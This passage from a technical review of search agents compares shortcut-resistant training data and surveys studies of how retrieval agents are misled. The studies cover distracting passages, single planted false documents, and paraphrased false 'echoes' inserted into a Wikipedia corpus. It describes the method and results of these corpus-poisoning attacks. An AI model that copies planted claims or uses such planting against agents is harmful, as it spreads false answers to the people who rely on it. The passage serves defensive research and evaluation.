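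The timing also depends on the agent. The next table shows results for a weaker agent, based on Qwen3.5-397B. REDSearcher is another public set of questions for training search agents.

| Measure | OpenSeeker | REDSearcher | FORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67.5% | 59.5% | 60.5% |
| Retrieval calls | 84.7 | 92.1 | 141.0 |
| Round in which the answer first appears | 9.3 | 18.7 | 46.9 |
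| Answer named before evidence | 31.9% | 11.8% | 10.7% |

The answer appears much later with FORT's questions than with REDSearcher's, even though the agent answers about the same share of each correctly. General difficulty therefore probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

Deng and colleagues also removed three of the controls one at a time and tested 3,000 questions for each version.

| Version of FORT | Correct answers | Retrieval calls | Round in which the answer first appears |
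|---|---|---|---|
| All controls | 64.2% | 92.3 | 16.1 |
| Without obscure subjects | 72.0% | 76.4 | 13.0 |
| Without derived facts | 67.3% | 78.6 | 14.2 |
| Without hiding exact values | 78.8% | 72.7 | 9.3 |

Hiding exact values had the largest effect, but it makes clues vaguer, and a generator that hides too much would eventually produce questions with several correct answers. In a manual check of 50 questions that the system had revised to remove shortcuts, 92% had a unique answer, compared with 96% before the revision. The share with unambiguous wording fell from 98% to 92%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

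### How much of FORT's training gain comes from avoiding shortcuts?

Deng and colleagues used FORT's questions to train smaller models as search agents by having them imitate 40,000 successful searches by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The largest agent, based on Qwen3.6-35B, improved from 62.9% to 83.3% on BrowseComp, close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 84.4%. Much of this gain could come from imitating a strong model rather than from FORT's questions.

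They also compare agents that share a base model.

| Base model | Other agent | FORT-Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 57.4% (REDSearcher) | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 71.5% (Apodex-mini) | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 76.5% (BigBang-V1) | 83.3% |

Agents that share a base model still differ in their training data and methods, and those differences can matter a lot. OpenSeeker's agent, for example, uses the same Qwen3-30B model as the first pair and also learned by imitation, but it scored only 29.5% on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions. It had 11,700 training examples, and FORT's teacher was a newer model. The 48-point gap is too large to attribute to shortcut-resistant questions.

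The 3.2-point lead from the experiment that matched the teacher and the number of searches is a much better estimate of what FORT's questions add.

### One shortcut under three tests

MuSiQue's filter could miss the sentence about the native of Eskerby. The filter would test whether a model can answer "In which town was ___ born?" from the passage about Merrick and a set of distractors. If the passage about Renn's birthplace confuses the model, the question passes, even if the sentence about the native of Eskerby is elsewhere in Wikipedia. This does no harm when the reader receives only MuSiQue's 20 paragraphs. But Yue and colleagues, like many others who train search agents, use MuSiQue's questions with a search of all Wikipedia. The distractors then offer no protection, and the agent may find the sentence.

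Dr. Free would detect the sentence if a search for the whole question returned it among the top results. The answer would then be about as probable with one search as with all the passages, so the question would receive little or no reward. If the sentence ranked lower, Dr. Free would not detect it, although a solver might still find it with a differently worded query.

FORT's test agent could find the sentence in any of its searches, and the record would show the early answer. However, FORT would flag the lighthouse question even if the sentence did not exist, because the intended route takes only two searches, well below the limit of 30 calls. This limit therefore suits questions that are meant to require long searches, but it can't distinguish a short question with a shortcut from one in which every hop is necessary.

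## When the passage is right, is skipping the reasoning a fault?

A sentence that answers the whole question is the best search result for someone who only wants to know where the lighthouse's architect was born. But a system that copies stated answers will also copy them when they are false.

### How much of the reasoning is redundant?

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIR3AG*, argue that much of the effort reasoning models put into retrieved passages is unnecessary. They had Qwen3 answer 500 HotpotQA questions from retrieved passages, then used GPT-4o-mini to sort Qwen3's written reasoning into two strategies. In 58.8% of responses, Qwen3 reasoned directly from the passages (context-grounded reasoning). In 39.0%, it compared the passages with its stored knowledge and used that knowledge to fill gaps or settle conflicts (knowledge-reconciled reasoning), and the other 2.2% were unclear.

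Their system, LiR3AG, is designed to keep the first strategy and drop the second. GPT-4o-mini discards irrelevant passages, puts the rest in the order the reasoning requires, and writes them out as numbered steps. Qwen3-8B then answers from these steps with its extended reasoning switched off. The table gives F1 scores.

| Set-up | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MultiHop-RAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
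| Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning | 40.3 | 48.9 | 61.1 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning | 44.5 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 50.1 | 63.4 | 65.4 | 41.0 |
| LiR3AG | 52.1 | 65.3 | 67.3 | 46.4 |

LiR3AG gains 6.2 to 22.5 points over the same small model without extended reasoning. It also cuts output tokens by an average of 98% and time by 58.6% compared with extended reasoning.

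However, as with rewritten passages, some of the reasoning has only moved to another model, here GPT-4o-mini. When Qwen3-8B selected and ordered the passages itself, it scored 34.4 on MuSiQue, lower than the 37.9 it reached by reasoning at length. On MultiHop-RAG, it still scored higher by selecting and ordering the passages than by reasoning at length, with 63.4 against 61.3.

Chen and colleagues also found that the second strategy usually appeared when the retrieved passages were irrelevant. The model first wrote that the text did not mention the necessary information, then drew on what it had learned in training. This produces long answers, but identifying when a passage lacks the answer is a useful check.

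Reasoning models write a lot after reaching an answer, even without retrieval. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, across five models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer. Some of those tokens may have been used to check the answer, and it is clear only afterward that the answer would not change.

### The cost of hiding a good passage

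If answer-revealing passages encourage copying, a developer might be tempted to rank them lower in a live system. Other passages would then take their place, and some of those mislead. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how strongly an irrelevant passage p misleads a model on a question q. They give the model only that passage and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer:

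distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If a model gives this reply with a probability of 0.1, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.9. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if its effect is above 0.8 and a weak one if it is below 0.2. They then paired each kind with a passage containing the right answer, using questions from Natural Questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of their seven models.

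| Model | Right passage alone | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |

Hard distractors lowered the seven models' scores by about 6 to 11 points, even with the right passage in the prompt. One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the distractor describes it as a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

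Losing the right passage altogether probably reduces accuracy far more. In a later test with five passages per question, Llama-3.1-8B answered 56.7% of Natural Questions correctly when at least one passage was relevant and 12.8% when none was. The two groups contained different questions, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

Rerankers make such a loss more dangerous, because the irrelevant passages they rank highly are also the most distracting. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found that dense retrievers returned at least one hard distractor in their top ten results for over 60% of questions. They also tried five ways of ordering the top five passages, and none significantly beat a random order. Moving a good passage from first to fourth place in a short list may therefore do little harm, but dropping it from the list could do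 a lot. Both studies used mainly single-hop questions, for which one passage is usually enough.

All this counts against using a selector like BAR-RAG's in a live system, and Sun and colleagues themselves discard it after training.

### When the stated answer is false

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted a page on his own website ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. According to Gizmodo, he got ChatGPT and Gemini to repeat the claim. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) classifies the case as an AI incident. Hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so a better search might not have found a correction.

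*DRNOISE* (2026) tests what happens when the correction is available. Each of its 100 tasks has two chains of records that lead to the right answer, but no single record states it. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on a certain date and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent can work out that it was Brindle Components by combining directories, certificates and delivery records. The researchers then add one short trade review that names Orison Fabrication instead.

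That single document lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. These models and MiMo v2.5 gave the planted answer on 73% to 98% of the tasks they had solved without the document. The agent software also matters, since GPT-5.4 lost only 48 points, instead of 66, in a different framework.

These results are good evidence that the models can do the reasoning but often don't when a document offers an answer. The test is deliberately hard, because the document states the false answer plainly and the models need several steps to work out the true one. If the review had named the right supplier, skipping the reasoning would have produced a correct answer sooner.

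### Echoes of one claim

Many web pages may repeat a claim while the source that could settle it appears only once. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *ECHOSPEC*, reproduced this situation with 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, a language model wrote a short passage that stated a false answer without support, then paraphrased it up to eight times. The researchers added these passages to the collection and left the real evidence in place. The agents answering the questions could run up to four searches, each returning three passages.

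In the first four models tested, one echo changed between 29% and 48% of previously correct answers to the false one, and eight echoes changed between 58% and 66%. One question asks when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. That person was William Randolph Hearst, who entered it in 1887, but the echoes gave 1890. Search-R1 searched once, found three echoes and answered 1890.

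Yang and colleagues also added echoes of the true answer, worded like the false ones except for the answer itself. Search-R1 stopped searching equally early with true and false echoes, averaging about 1.9 searches compared with 2.49 without echoes. Across the four models, eight true echoes raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, and eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%.

False echoes cause errors partly by displacing the evidence. The next table covers questions that each model answered correctly without echoes. The "primary passage" is the original Wikipedia passage that states the answer.

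| Model | Found the primary passage, with one echo → eight | Gave the false answer after finding it, eight echoes | Gave the false answer without finding it, eight echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.6% → 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Trained with exact-match rewards | 72.0% → 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |
| Trained with a penalty for wrong answers | 65.4% → 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% |

They conclude that the agents weigh evidence well once they have it but often fail to reach it. Another of their tests suggests that this is only part of the problem. They forced Search-R1 to search at least three times and hid passages it had already received. The share of all runs that found the primary passage rose from 14.0% to 29.5%, but the share of correct answers overturned by eight echoes fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%. Agents often used the extra searches on the false answer, and some still followed the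 echoes after finding the evidence.

### What exact-match rewards do to abstention

When no passage supports an answer, the agent should abstain. When Yang and colleagues deleted the primary passage and anything else that gave the answer away, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of the questions. After up to 100 steps of training with exact-match rewards, it abstained on only 3% to 14%, depending on the run.

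The arithmetic of the reward explains why. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. An answer that is correct with probability p has an expected reward of p − (1 − p)λ, so answering pays when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

Exact match does not penalise wrong answers (λ = 0), so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. With a penalty of λ = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

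Some of the drop in abstention did little harm, because much of the original 47% was indiscriminate refusal. Every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present.

Adding a penalty λ is not enough under ordinary GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight attempts abstain and four are wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether λ is 0.1 or 10, so the size of the penalty has no effect. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the group's mean reward without dividing.

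### Training an agent to look past the echoes

Their remedy, EchoSpec, varies the collection for each training question. It duplicates the primary passage, deletes it, edits it to change the correct answer, or adds true or false echoes. An agent that always copies the most frequent claim will fail in some of these versions.

First, the agent imitates 3,582 searches by a larger model, which had received the names of the right articles as a hint. The researchers kept only searches that followed the evidence from one article to the next, and removed the hint. Reinforcement learning follows, with these rewards:

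- 1 for a correct answer after retrieving the primary passage, or for abstaining when that passage is missing
- 0.25 for a correct answer without retrieving the primary passage
- 0 for abstaining on an answerable question
- −0.1 for a wrong answer

A separate bonus rewards retrieving the primary passage and the bridge articles, whatever the agent then answers. The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

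| Measure | Untrained | Exact-match rewards | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overturned by eight false echoes | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Primary passage found despite eight echoes | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| Accuracy with eight false echoes | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Abstention when the evidence is missing | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |
| Exact match on seven ordinary benchmarks | 28.8% | 36.5% | 34.9% |
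| Share of given answers that were correct on those benchmarks | 41.1% | 37.2% | 47.1% |

EchoSpec halves the effect of the echoes and lowers exact match by 1.6 points compared with ordinary training on the same questions. On the question about Flannery, the trained agent looked up Flannery, then Hearst, and answered 1887.

The imitation stage seems essential. Without it, eight echoes overturned 69.4% of correct answers, and with imitation alone they overturned 47.2%. Abstention remains imprecise, because the trained agent also abstains on 27.8% of questions whose evidence is intact. The agent was also less resistant to echoes from a language model that wrote none of its training echoes. Eight of these overturned 38.8% of correct answers, compared with 19.0% for eight echoes like those in its training.

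Filtering the retrieved passages is an alternative to retraining. TrustRAG, a filter that removes clusters of similar text, cut the share of overturned answers to 22.8%, lower than with EchoSpec. But accuracy with eight false echoes was only 9.4%, because removing the echoes does not supply the missing evidence. With this filter, the model abstained on the question about Flannery.

### What suspicion costs when the claim is true

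An agent that distrusts repeated claims will sometimes reject correct ones. The table shows accuracy on Yang and colleagues' two test sets. A different language model wrote the echoes in each set.

| Collection | Search-R1 | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|
| No echoes | 24.1%, 28.5% | 25.9%, 28.6% |
| Eight true echoes | 62.5%, 50.7% | 44.2%, 43.3% |
| Eight false echoes | 5.5%, 8.1% | 17.9%, 15.4% |

Without echoes, the two agents do about equally well. With true echoes, EchoSpec loses 18 points on the first set and 7 on the second.

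Suppose every question had either eight true echoes or eight false ones. EchoSpec would then give more correct answers than Search-R1 only if more than about 60% of questions in the first set, or 50% in the second, had false ones. On most subjects, repeated claims are probably false less often than that. EchoSpec compares better if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as it would in medicine or law, because Search-R1 almost never abstains. So whether the shortcut is a fault in live use depends on how reliable the collection is and how much harm an error does.

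### Handing the agent the right page

Some agents have the opposite problem and fail to use a good page. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied this in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, using BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model had first answered wrongly from memory. Two agents, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, searched for the answer, sometimes with their earlier mistake included in the conversation.

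In one condition, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the agents' initial search results. The agents could see its title and a short preview but had to open it to read the full text. They opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. In another condition, the researchers put the decisive passage in the prompt.

| Change in accuracy compared with an unaided search | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
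|---|---|---|
| Correct page placed first | +10.0 points | +22.0 points |
| Decisive passage in the prompt | +26.0 points | +57.1 points |

With only about 25 questions per agent, these estimates are rough, and the 10-point gain could be due to chance. The pattern was similar in a larger comparison, where returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer pages found by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5.

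Nemotron had the decisive passage in its prompt, but in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then gave no answer. Only 21 runs were scored as correct, and four more had the right answer in a format that the scoring program rejected. With the same passages and no search tool, it answered correctly 89% of the time, so the shortcut would have been the better policy here.

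An earlier mistake can also override good evidence. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that contained the answer and began some conversations with the model's own wrong answer, stated confidently. In those conversations, Nemotron lost 16.1 points, while the other three lost 2 points or less. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss lost 12.6. Many of gpt-oss's losses were refusals rather than agreement with the user.

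### Keep, disperse or withhold

The right treatment of an answer-bearing passage depends on what the system is for.

| Purpose | What to do with the passage | Check that would reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Live use | Keep it, and give the model its text | Plant a false passage for some questions and delete the evidence for others |
| Benchmark for reasoning over several passages | Disperse the facts, and withhold leaked copies of the test | Try each passage alone, one search for the whole question, and all the passages together |
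| Training for such reasoning | Disperse the facts for most questions, keep some passages that state an answer but make some of them false, and withhold the evidence from others | Remove the first-hop passage, and add true and false echoes |

In live use, the sentence about the native of Eskerby should stay at the top. The developer's main concern is whether the system would detect an error in it. Requiring two pages to agree would not be enough, since eight pages gave the same wrong year, 1890, for Hearst's entry into publishing. The second page has to be an independent source, preferably the original one. Checking every answer this way would be slow, so it makes most sense where errors would do serious harm or where anybody can publish to the collection. Pagadala and colleagues also recommend recording which pages an agent found, which it opened, what text reached the model and why the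 run ended. A developer can then tell whether the search was poor or the agent never opened a page it had found.

A benchmark for looking things up should keep the sentence that gives the answer away. If the benchmark is meant to test two-hop reasoning, its designers should remove that sentence and leave the two facts in separate passages. Testing each question with both passages together guards against questions that are hard only because they are unclear.

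For training, EchoSpec suggests an alternative to removing the sentence. Some questions can include a true statement of the answer, and others the same statement naming Port Lorne, with both supporting passages present each time. Copying the statement is then rewarded only some of the time, while following the evidence works in both cases. If the developer withholds the evidence, the correct output must be to abstain. Amiraz and colleagues instead kept the original answer as the target when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on hard distractors, half the time without a relevant passage. Compared with training on ordinary search results, this raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 21.0% to 32.0% when the passages lacked the answer, but lowered it from 62.4% to 59.8% when they contained it. As with RAFT, the model had probably learned to rely more on memory.
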